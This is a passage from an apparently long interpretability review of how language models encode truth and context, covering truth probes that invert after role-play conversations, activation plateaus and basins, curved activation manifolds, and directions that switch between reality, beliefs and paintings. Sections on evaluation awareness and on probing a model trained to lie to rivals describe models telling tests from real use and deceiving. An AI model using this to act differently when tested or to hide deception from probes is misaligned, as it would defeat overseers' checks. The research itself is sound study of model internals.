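Lampinen and colleagues first tested a conversation in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers, and the model then gives two false ones. The announcement alone greatly weakened the probe's separation between factual and non-factual answers, and the two examples reversed it. A probe for ethical answers reversed as well. The factuality probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, since that is normally the factual one. They therefore refitted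 it on generic questions asked both with no preceding text and on opposite day, always labelled by the real facts, so that it had to separate true answers from false ones whether or not the prompt reversed them.

They then tested it on two longer conversations written for or by other models, which they replayed as though Gemma had taken part. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Throughout both, the probe kept classifying generic facts correctly, but the margin became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. For instance, the probe now rated "yes" as the more factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). The share of questions that the model itself answered correctly changed in a similar way.

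| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect as the replayed one. In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. Stories had far less effect than the conversations. The margin hardly moved after the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. It moved somewhat more with a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious.

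The change was also partly reversible. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user said the conversation had been an evaluation and the model criticized its earlier answers. The margin for chakra questions then moved substantially back towards the facts, though it did not become positive again. The changes were similar but weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little.

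The researchers found a direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the factual answer was "yes". Steering the model by adding this direction made it say "yes" more often when there was no conversation, but less often at the end of the chakras conversation. A steering vector tested at the start of a conversation may therefore have the opposite effect later. Length alone doesn't cause this reversal, because the effect did not reverse at the end of the consciousness conversation.

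### Three explanations of the inversion

Lampinen and colleagues favour the idea that the representations adapt to a role, because the margin followed whichever side of the argument the model was playing. The simplest explanation is that the conversation changed what the model treats as true, but the same result means that any such change can't have been very firm. The weak effect of stories also fits adaptation to a role, because a narrator makes the strange claims in a story, whereas the model appears to have made them itself in the conversations.

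On this second explanation, the probe tracks what the current character would say. The opposite-day refit rules out only the crudest version of this explanation. On opposite day the speaker knows the real answer and says the reverse, so in every training example the factual answer is also the one the speaker believes. The probe therefore could not learn to distinguish the two, which differ only when the model plays someone who believes in chakras.

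*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls such complete agreement between two labels *perfect aliasing* and shows that it can badly mislead. One experiment used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be reading either. On the rival trials its AUROC was 0.006, as if the model had reversed its code for truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model clearly still held the true bit. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, though, and it may have read a stored copy of the bit, which was stated in the prompt.

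If the second explanation is right, a better-trained probe should be able to read ordinary facts while the model is in character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a wizard from Harry Potter and an astronomer who believes the sun circles the Earth. The researchers placed a true answer and an in-character false answer after the same description of the character and checked which one a probe rated as true. Older probes had AUROCs between 0.33 and 0.90 in Llama 3.3 70B. Many were detecting whether an answer followed instructions. In tasks where only the false answer had the requested format, nearly all the older probes rated it above the true one.

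Their own probe, trained on cities, translations and chemical symbols, scored 0.976 with the characters. Its training data included examples in which the prompt required the wrong answer, but none that involved the 15 characters. The code it found for ordinary facts therefore holds both in and out of character. This is strong evidence for a shared code, although the probe did worst on the fictional characters.

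In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also found that playing a character changes a model's words more than its internal code for truth. When prompted to play a historical figure such as Darwin, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that figure every time. The character had some effect on the probe, which scored falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as light travelling through an ether, as closer to true than falsehoods the figure would have rejected. But even when the researchers trained the model on in-character answers, the believed falsehoods moved only 0.05 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. Training that made a model broadly misaligned moved some harmful falsehoods 0.28 of the way.

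These results are hard to reconcile with the inverted margins in Gemma. Both von Klinski and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues trained their probes on reversed answers, yet only Lampinen and colleagues' probe inverted. That probe read a one-word answer after a long conversation, while von Klinski and colleagues' probe read the end of a full sentence after a short description of a character. None of the studies varied these conditions separately. A direct test would apply von Klinski and colleagues' probe at the end of the chakras conversation. If it still read the facts correctly, Lampinen and colleagues' probe was probably tracking what the character would say.

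The third possibility is that the direction changed meaning. The reversed steering effect is some evidence for this, though it involves another direction at an earlier token. Truth directions also respond to things other than truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even irrelevant context moves statements along them. But in both conversations, the same direction still classified generic facts correctly. Its meaning would have to have changed for only one topic, which is less plausible than a code that also reflects what the character believes.

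### Why a single switch doesn't fit

The contrast between generic facts and the topic of conversation bears directly on the three layouts. Suppose that the conversation adds a tag t to every activation. The probe's score for each answer then changes by the same amount, w·t, and the margin doesn't change at all:

(φ(q, a⁺) + w·t) − (φ(q, a⁻) + w·t) = φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)

A constant tag therefore can't invert the margin. Moving the whole conversation into a region with an unrelated code wouldn't invert it either, because the margin for generic facts would then fall to around zero. A region with a reversed code would invert generic facts too, as happened with the first probe on opposite day.

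More likely, the code stayed the same and the model used it to mark different answers as true for the claims at issue. A believer in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. The model might keep a separate set of facts for the character, but it would have to represent them in the shared code. A tag could help indirectly by selecting which of two stored views the model retrieves for a question, much like the router that Steele and colleagues found by patching.

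The case against a single switch has some weaknesses. Lampinen and colleagues chose the probe's layer by how well the probe read generic facts in the same conversations, which favours finding that those facts survive. The result was similar across most later layers, but another method, which finds a truth direction without labels, often failed on generic facts after a conversation. The researchers also acknowledge that the question itself might change the model's role. If a physics question takes the model out of character and a chakra question puts it back, a single switch that flips with each question could produce the same pattern. The evidence comes from only a few conversations.

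### From possible to impossible

A model that keeps fiction apart from reality might also represent how far an event departs from the real world. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their sentences described events that were probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between the activations of matched sentences to get a direction. They then classified new pairs of sentences by checking which sentence's activation lay further along that direction.

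In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions also worked on other datasets with different kinds of violation, such as a person born with two wings or a laptop buying a teacher. *Shades of Zero* (2025) reports that the average probabilities models give to sentences follow the same order, from probable to inconceivable. But the directions classified individual pairs at least as well as sentence probabilities did, and sometimes far better.

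The code for possibility is graded. Lepori and colleagues used three directions in Gemma 2 9B's activations to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The predictions were 94% for staying awake for five hours, 67% for five days and 25% for five years, and the actual shares were 100%, 53% and 5%. Predictions based on sentence probabilities were around 60% for all three. Intermediate events thus tend to have intermediate positions, as expected if the space is continuous.

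However, the sentences stood alone, so "impossible" always meant impossible in the real world. A test of layout would place the same sentences in a fairy tale. If the sentence about cleaning a cloud moved towards "possible" while the one about cleaning a car stayed put, the direction would measure plausibility within the story. If the cloud sentence stayed on the impossible side, the model would still represent real-world plausibility inside the fairy tale.

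### Does the model take its situation to be a test?

A model may well also use a tag to mark whether a prompt comes from a test or an ordinary user, because most facts are the same in both contexts. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes separate the two kinds of prompt and carry over well to new data. But tests usually have numbered options and set phrases, so the probes may be detecting these features.

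Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format by rewriting ordinary requests as exam questions. A probe trained in the usual way on Llama 3.1 8B labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational prompts from a test dataset. A probe trained on all four combinations of purpose and format mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and none of the conversational test prompts. This is better evidence of a code for purpose, but the training and test examples came from the same four collections, so the probe could have learned to recognize the collections instead.

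In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) took the direction from 16 pairs of short prompts that named either a real user or an AI evaluator, so that it wouldn't reflect differences in format. In the best layer of each of six models, the direction separated real user prompts from test prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, though these prompts still differed in format, which may have helped. In some layers of the Olmo models the AUROC was below 0.5, so the direction doesn't mean the same thing throughout the network. Its readings correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether answers mentioned a test, although steering along it could make models mention tests more often.

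### What a probe's score can't show

A powerful probe can learn a task by itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. A researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real property, its success is weak evidence of how the model organizes information.

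A control task doesn't show whether the answer was already in the text, so Garg also compares probes with a classifier that sees only the text. Earlier probes could read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model with 94–98% accuracy. The text classifier reached 92–98%, because the conversations were written by language models playing users who reveal these attributes. The probe scores therefore give no evidence either way about whether the model represents its users.

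Comparing probe scores across contexts requires knowing the best possible score in each. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity they had to infer. On a different kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information. Measured against the floor and the best possible score, the probe recovered 78% of the available information before the change and 82% after it, so the drop in R² doesn't show that the code failed to carry over.

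Training a new probe in each context can also create differences. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B on 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes trained separately for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival trials, as if some wordings had reversed the code. A single probe applied to all 14 versions never scored below 0.875. For one version, both probes were perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the separately trained probe scored 0.080 and the shared probe scored 0.986.

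Even a probe that reads the right property in every context doesn't show that the model uses that property. In most of their experiments, Lampinen and colleagues measured activations at an answer they had supplied, so those activations can't have caused the model to produce it.

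## The geometry of activations: plateaus, clusters and curved surfaces

The separate-regions and continuous-space views differ on whether the space between the activations that real text produces is empty. Probes don't show whether it is, because they only read properties from those activations. Experiments that move an activation along a straight line have mostly found regions with sharp edges, while studies that map where real activations lie have mostly found smooth curves.

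### Plateaus and jumps

In the blending experiment described earlier, Janiak and colleagues moved from one prompt's activation, A, to another's, B, and looked for jumps in the output. They changed only the last token's activation, just after the first layer, and left the rest of the first prompt in place.

The pattern of flat stretches separated by a jump extended beyond a few hand-picked prompts to the typical curve for 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The curve was steeper in larger models and sharpened during training. In addition, a flat slice through three activations was coloured according to which of the three the output resembled. The colours blended smoothly before training but formed solid patches with sharp borders afterwards. In some slices, one patch seemed to split in two during training.

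The MLPs contain thousands of gates, units that let a signal through or hold it back. An MLP behaves almost linearly while no gate changes sign, so the gates divide activation space into a vast number of small, nearly linear pieces. The stable regions must be far larger than these pieces, because Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between A and B for a single jump in the output. A sharp edge therefore probably isn't just the point where one small part of the network switches on.

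Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024) had already described such plateaus in the older model GPT-2. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs fixed during the blending, whereas holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the edge between them, so the sharpness of an edge depends partly on how many layers follow the intervention. This probably explains why Janiak and colleagues found a smoother jump in Qwen2-1.5B when they blended activations after the seventh layer instead of the first.

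### Worlds or next-word predictions?

Using the first layer also limits what we can infer from the regions. After one layer, the last token's activation mostly encodes the last word and a little of its context. The other tokens keep their original activations, which later layers can still use through attention. Moving from A to B is therefore more like replacing a word than changing the world the text describes.

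The prompts in each example pair differed only in their last word. After "And then she picked up the phone to call her", Qwen2-0.5B's top prediction was "mom". With "him" in place of "her", it was a full stop. The output changed abruptly between these two prompts, although they describe almost the same scene. Between two sentences about students in a library, one ending in "pages of" and the other in "pages in", it changed almost linearly. These regions seem to group activations by what is likely to come next. In larger Qwen2 models, the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker, which Janiak and colleagues attribute to more precise predictions even for similar prompts. If better predictions bring finer distinctions, the regions are unlikely to correspond to a small set of world models.

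They also mention that Gemma models were an exception to the pattern. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B and five other models. They rotated activations, which keeps their length constant, instead of blending them, so the exception may depend on the method or the version of Gemma.

Their main question was which directions break a plateau most easily. They took the average difference between matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and rotated unrelated activations towards it until the change in a late layer passed a threshold. They then did the same with mixtures of two directions, such as gender and wealth, and fitted the breaking points with

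(x/a)^p + (y/b)^p = 1

where x and y are the amounts of the two directions in the push, and a and b are the amounts at which each breaks the plateau by itself. With p = 2 the breaking points form an ellipse, and neither direction is special. A larger p means that mixtures have to go further. The average was 2.42 for the meaningful directions and 2.03 for random ones. This is a small effect, since at p = 2.42 an even mixture has to go only about 6% further than it would at p = 2.

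The same directions stood out when the starting activations came from Chinese Wikipedia or computer code instead of English web text. This would be expected if contexts share a code, and is harder to explain if regions have unrelated codes. But the test shows only that the model is sensitive to a direction in each context, not that the direction means the same thing in each.

### Basins for whole languages

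The best evidence for regions that correspond to a context comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved an activation around a circle,

γ(θ) = r(x̂ cos θ + û sin θ)

where r is the activation's length, x̂ its direction and û a direction at right angles to it. They then ran the whole circle through several layers and measured how fast the result moved as θ changed. Where it moves slowly, the layers are pulling nearby activations together, and the researchers call such a stretch a basin. A peak in speed is a barrier, where the layers push activations apart.

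A barrier usually separated two activations from random pieces of real text, while two artificial activations with similar statistics usually lay in the same basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real from artificial pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.938 in every model tested. So the layers respond differently to real activations than to random points nearby. But if almost any two unrelated tokens have a barrier between them, a barrier between a textbook and a fairy tale wouldn't show that the model has a separate world model for each.

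Their experiment with languages compares contexts rather than just words. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations separately over English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles and examined the plane through the three averages. The plane contained three basins, and each sampled activation lay in the basin of its own language. English, which dominates the training data, had the largest basin. When they moved an activation from the English basin to the Chinese one, the model's top prediction changed from English to Chinese text.

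The basins also helped with steering. Finlayson and colleagues chose the strength of the steering vector separately for each activation, so that the activation landed at the bottom of the Chinese basin. On web text, 6.6% of top predictions were still not Chinese, compared with 8.2% at the best fixed strength. The improvement on Wikipedia was smaller, from 11.2% to 10.6%.

Still, these basins need not be separate regions in the sense that matters for world models. Adding one constant vector, without any tuning, made 59% of Llama's top predictions Chinese, and a language tag would be just such a vector. The researchers checked which script the model produced, not whether it still drew on the same facts, and most facts are the same in both languages anyway. If the model used a shared code for facts plus a language tag, and later layers responded sharply to the tag, that would also produce three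 basins with barriers between them. The researchers also ran some of the tests, including the one that linked basins to the language of the output, with the preceding text removed. Those results describe how layers process a single token's activation without attention to a longer text.

### Activation space as thousands of regions

Shafran and colleagues assume regions from the start and ask how well they describe the activations. Their method, a *mixture of factor analyzers*, adds noise, ε, to the earlier formula for separate regions:

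x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here x is an activation in region k, and z is a list of ten numbers, one for each of the region's local directions. Activations from one region form a Gaussian cloud that is densest in the middle and stretched along these directions. The regions overlap, so the method gives each one a responsibility for x, which is the probability that x came from that region, calculated in the same way as the probability of each coin earlier. The researchers fitted such mixtures to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million activations for each fit.

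To test whether the regions capture something the models use, they relied on a benchmark in which a method has to find the part of an activation that carries one fact, such as a city's continent. Patching that part should then change the model's answer accordingly. In the multiple-choice task, the part to find is the position of the right option. These are the scores for Llama, in percent:

| Method | Continent | Language | Country | Multiple choice |
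|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of greatest variation | 74.0 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 74.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 65.6 |
| Gaussian regions | 81.6 | 67.3 | 62.8 | 70.5 |
| Mask learned from labelled examples | 78.1 | 63.1 | 60.4 | 75.0 |
| Subspace learned from labelled examples | 81.1 | 69.1 | 64.1 | 91.7 |

On the facts about cities, the Gaussian regions clearly beat the sparse autoencoder and nearly matched the best supervised method. In Gemma, the centres alone were enough for these facts, but on the multiple-choice task, removing the local directions cut the score from 80% to 39%. For steering, moving an activation towards a region's centre achieved a median score about twice that of sparse autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at one layer. Prompting the model to discuss the topic worked better than either method.

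The success with continents counts slightly against the separate-regions view, because a city's continent is a fact about the city, not a context in which facts hold. If an activation's region encodes the continent, then regions of this kind are part of how the model stores facts, rather than each containing a separate set of facts.

A good fit doesn't show that the boundaries are real either, because a mixture can cover a smooth curved surface with small flat patches. Several results suggest this is happening. Regions for happiness and surprise, for example, lie next to each other in a larger area for emotions. When Shafran and colleagues examined 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. Using more regions made each one narrower but did not consistently improve steering, and no result shows that 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 is the true number.

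Sparse autoencoders can break up a surface in the same way. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes an example in *The World Inside Neural Networks*. A curve in a language model's activations orders words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The autoencoder divided this curve among more than 20 features, with labels such as 'Words beginning with "Hor"' and "Words beginning with or containing the prefix 'Port'". None of the labels is about rhyme. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes that when a surface is split up this way, its features strongly inhibit one another. Features that never occur together may therefore be neighbouring pieces of one surface, even though they look like separate regions.

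### Curved surfaces for beliefs and days of the week

A continuous surface is easiest to recognize when researchers know which quantity should vary along it. *The Shape of Beliefs* gave Llama 3.2 lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the distribution's mean varied from 300 to 700 and its standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations lay along a smooth, strongly curved line. They also lay along such a line when the standard deviation varied and the mean stayed at 500.

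They then trained probes for particular means. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 became worse at telling neighbouring means apart the further those means were from this range. The directions of the probes also changed gradually, so they could work out a probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400. The continuous-space view predicts that probes will become less accurate gradually in this way.

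The curve also matters for steering the model, for example from a predicted mean of 300 to one of 500. Adding part of the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 shifts the predicted mean but makes the predictions far too spread out. Moving along the curve shifts the mean and keeps the spread close to 100.

The model doesn't follow this curve when the numbers themselves change. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the researchers switched the mean to 700. The model's predictions soon centred on the new mean, but they first became much broader, which suggests uncertainty about the input. The model did not make narrow predictions around 400, then 500, then 600. So even when a continuous surface connects two states, a context switch may not follow the obvious route along it.

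*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with ordinary concepts. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week, and they drew a smooth curve through them. Months also formed a loop, while letters and ages formed open curves.

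They also fitted a curve to the model's predictions, which form a loop for weekdays too, because the model gives a little probability to the days next to the right one. Distances along the curve of activations matched distances along the curve of predictions much better than straight-line distances did. To test whether the shape matters for behaviour, they moved activations from one value to another, either along the curve or straight across, and measured how far the model's predictions strayed from their natural curve:

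E = ∫₀¹ min_q [−log Σᵢ √(pᵢ(t) qᵢ)] dt

where p(t) is the model's prediction at point t on the path and q ranges over the natural curve. A low E means that the model behaves throughout as it might on a real question.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | E, along the curve | E, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
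| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Following the curve from Monday to Thursday made the model predict Tuesday and then Wednesday. On straight paths, the probability often jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

Part of this advantage is built in, because the curve runs through the average activations for the days in between, where natural predictions are expected. In a second experiment, which is less open to this objection, the researchers started from a path of natural predictions and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the location of the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path was closer to that curve (R² = 0.77) than a straight line was (0.42). For ages the match was weaker, at 0.47 against 0.24. Even so, the exact course of the curve is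 uncertain. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) reports that on the weekday task, a smooth curve through the averages also leaves the cloud of real activations, while a path learned from the activations themselves stays inside it.

Weekdays and letters are also discrete. No question has an answer halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the researchers interpolated the stretches between the averages. The lists of numbers are better here because a list can have any mean.

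### Empty zones on the road up a hill

The clearest picture of the space around a curve comes from an image-prediction network, not a language model. Wurgaft and colleagues trained it to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley from the current image and the driver's action. The activations for different positions of the car formed a thin string in a 64-dimensional space. When the researchers moved an activation along the string, the predicted images showed the car driving smoothly up the hill.

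Along a straight line between two positions, the car became blurred or appeared in several places at once. Goodfire describes these stretches as "voids" that the model can't handle. Some straight lines crossed the string at an unrelated position, and the car suddenly appeared at that position before blurring again. The images are good evidence because anyone can see that they are wrong. Wurgaft and colleagues also compare the activations with a probability distribution over positions, but they compute this distribution from the activations' distances to the average activation for each position, so the two were almost certain to agree.

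The string closes into a loop, even though the road is not a loop. Activations are similar when the car is at the left wall and when it is at the goal on the right, apparently because both scenes look distinctive. As with the ring of steering directions in Jerpelea's experiment, two states can be close in activation space without being close in the world.

### Discrete across, continuous along

Sharp-edged plateaus are compatible with smooth curves because the experiments that find them move through different parts of the space. Suppose the seven weekdays lie evenly on a circle with a radius of 1, so that neighbouring days are 0.87 apart. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, which is almost the distance between neighbouring days. A researcher who blends Monday into Thursday along this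 line therefore moves the model between two familiar states through activations unlike any it normally produces, while one who follows the circle sees a gradual change.

This also explains why similar prompts gave Janiak and colleagues a nearly straight line. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the gap between a straight line and the path along a smooth surface shrinks with the square of the distance between the endpoints, so halving the distance between two activations cuts the gap to about a quarter.

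Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that if real activations lie on a surface, later layers may push an activation that is slightly off the surface back onto it, so the output hardly changes. On this reading, a plateau's width shows how far an activation can move off the surface before later layers take it somewhere else. Finlayson and colleagues likewise expect that activations for the same token in slightly different contexts may lie on a low-dimensional surface, even though more distant activations occupy separate basins.

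*Personas*, the characters a model can take on, are closer to the contexts at issue than weekdays are. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that straight paths between some pairs of personas crossed areas where no persona's activations lay, and that the model behaved incoherently there. Between other pairs, the surface was nearly flat, so the straight path almost coincided with the path along the surface. The paper proposes dividing the length of the path along the surface by the length of the straight path to measure how much the curvature matters for a given pair. For opposite points on a circle, this ratio would be π/2, or about 1.57.

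A surface can also be continuous and still have something like borders. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) compared several accounts of how six models arrange numbers. In every layer of the main analysis, a scale with extra distance between numbers with different digit counts, such as 99 and 100, matched the activations better than a plain continuous scale. The move from 99 to 100 is therefore a larger step along a scale that continues on both sides. Fiction and non-fiction might have a similar border between them, with some intermediate texts, but fewer than elsewhere, and a larger change in activations from one text to the next.

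None of this shows that a surface connects fiction with physics. A mean, a weekday and the position of a car are facts that vary within one context, and a model with separate regions could have a smooth curve for weekdays in each region, possibly with different shapes. The curved surfaces weaken the case for separate regions that relies on straight-line jumps, but they don't settle whether contexts that disagree about the facts lie on one surface or in separate regions.

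### What a decisive measurement would need

To find out, researchers would need real texts between the two contexts. These texts might describe the same flying or resting carpet in a news report, a historical novel, a realistic story with one inexplicable event, and a fairy tale. Each should end with the same sentence, so that a different last word can't cause a jump. It would also help to compare activations in the middle layers, after attention has brought in the context, and to patch all the tokens that describe the scene, so that the old context doesn't remain elsewhere in the text.

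The intermediate texts would have to be clearly intermediate, not just ambiguous, because an ideal predictor with separate blocks also has in-between states early in a text. More text moves those states towards one block or the other, but the activations for a realistic story with one miracle should stay in the middle however long the story gets.

With such texts, researchers could look for a route from the news report to the fairy tale that moves only between nearby real activations. They would choose the route whose longest step is shortest. If adding more intermediate texts keeps shortening that step until it is no longer than the steps within news or within fairy tales, the contexts are connected. If it stays long, there is a real gap between them. Researchers could then patch the activations along the route into the model to see whether its answers about the carpet change gradually,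 and compare the results with those from a straight path between the same endpoints.

A gap could come from either separate regions or a tag. To tell which, the researchers would have to subtract each context's average activation and then compare the code for the carpet's position at each stage of the route. A constant code would favour a tag, and one that rotates gradually, as the probes for the mean did in Llama 3.2, would favour a continuous space. Separate regions would require both a gap and unrelated codes on either side of it.

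Wurgaft and colleagues used a task that would allow a cleaner version. They placed arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk in which each step moved to a neighbouring word. The model learned which words were neighbours from the prompt alone, and its activations formed a curved sheet on which the researchers could change a word's row without changing its column. One could arrange the same 25 words on two conflicting grids, then turn one grid into the other by swapping two words at a time. Every grid along the way would be a complete and consistent world, and a long enough walk would leave little doubt about which grid the model was in.

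## Interventions that change which context a model answers from

If a small tag determines whether a model answers about the real cup or the painted one, changing the tag should change the answer, even though both cups' colours are still in the text. The same change should also work for other contexts, such as beliefs or memories, whereas the separate-regions view gives no particular reason to expect that. Researchers have tested this with patching and steering.

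### Mental spaces

The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts *mental spaces*. In his theory, phrases like "in the painting", "Alice believes" and "last year" all work the same way, by opening a partial picture of a situation in which a familiar object can have different properties. Formal semantics, which studies meaning with the tools of logic, treats these contexts as different in kind. The past tense changes the time we are talking about, a hypothetical concerns other possible worlds, and a statement about someone's beliefs can become false when we swap one name for another name of the same person. If Superman flew yesterday, then Clark Kent did too, because they are the same person. But Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does.

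To find out which theory describes language models better, Steele and colleagues wrote texts in which an object had one colour in reality and another in one of nine kinds of context, including paintings, beliefs, dreams, the past and hypotheticals. Each text ended with a neutral mention of the object, such as "Consider the cup." Probes on Qwen2.5-3B at that last mention read the real colour with 0.96 accuracy and the other colour with 0.94, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four colours. A direction that distinguished reality from a film also worked across properties such as hair, wealth and height, so it didn't encode colour.

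### Swapping part of an activation

To find the part of the activation that selects the context, they used *distributed alignment search*, which learns the directions to swap. They ran the model on the text with both colours and on a donor text about the painting. If h is the activation at the last mention of the cup and h_d is the matching activation from the donor, the swap produces

h′ = h + RRᵀ(h_d − h)

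where the columns of R are a few perpendicular directions of length 1. Along all other directions, the activation keeps its own values. Training adjusts only R, never the model, to make the painted colour as probable as possible. The results on new examples for Qwen2.5-3B were:

| Directions swapped | Answers giving the painted colour |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58% |
| One hand-built direction | 58% |
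| One learned direction | 88% |
| Two learned directions | 97% |
| Four learned directions | 100% |

Four of the model's 2,048 dimensions were enough for full control, and in Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B a single direction was enough. Swapping along the hand-built direction, the difference between the average activations for the two contexts, did no better than swapping along a random one. Adding the hand-built direction to the activation instead changed 48% of answers, which is within the range of 16% to 58% for 20 random directions. Random swaps already produce the painted colour more than half the time, so the learned directions improve on them by only 42 percentage points.

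The donor text also contains a colour, so the swap might have carried over "green" instead of "painting". In a control on Qwen models, the painting in the donor text had a different colour from the painting in the model's own text. The model still switched to the painted colour from its own text, and gave the donor's colour at most 13% of the time. The swap therefore mostly changes which context the model answers from.

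### One switch for several kinds of context

Next, they trained eight directions on one kind of context and applied them unchanged to others. They measured success with a transfer index,

(c − r)/(s − r)

where c is the share of answers that changed in the other contexts, s the share in the context used for training, and r the share for random directions. An index of 0 means that the learned directions did no better than random ones, and 1 means that they worked as well as in their own context.

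| Model | Same kind of context | Other kinds | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance that an index of 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. All three averages met that threshold, though some individual runs on Qwen and Falcon3 fell slightly short. Directions trained on the past controlled statements about the future in 81–90% of cases. Paintings were the weakest training context in all three models. Belief was no further from hypotheticals than from other kinds of context, which fits Fauconnier's theory better than the logicians' distinction. However, Steele and colleagues did not test any sentences involving the Superman problem, in which two names refer to one person.

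These results are hard to explain if each kind of context has a region with an unrelated code, because the transfer index should then be close to 0. But the shared directions might not identify the specific context. Each text contained only reality and one alternative, so a code for "not reality" would have been enough. Qwen2.5-3B must be able to make finer distinctions, since it answered at least 85% of questions correctly when one object had different colours in up to four contexts. A better test would use a text in which a cup has one colour in reality, another in a painting and a third in Anna's belief. If directions trained on paintings select only the painted colour, they identify the painting. If they select either the painted colour or the one in Anna's belief, they only move the model away from reality.

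The study of belief by Steele and colleagues gives some reason to expect finer tags. The directions that select a character's belief were nearly perpendicular to those that select reality, and neither set could replace the other. The model therefore doesn't seem to switch between belief and reality along a single axis. Nested contexts also appear to have their own tags. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", the directions that selected the past belief had no effect on questions about the present one.

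Belief and reality share a code for colour. Directions trained to change the colour in a character's belief also changed the reported real colour, with 87–95% of the effect they had on the belief, as the shared-space-with-tag view predicts. A linear probe identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, so the colour words also carry information about their context, but that information isn't in the directions that control the colour.

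All this evidence comes from template sentences, and the tests across kinds of context used models with about 3 billion parameters. The contexts differ only in arbitrary facts, so the cup experiments don't test whether rules that hold in only one source, such as what can fly in a fairy tale, require separate directions.

### Looking up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct finds the right value when a question names a context. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

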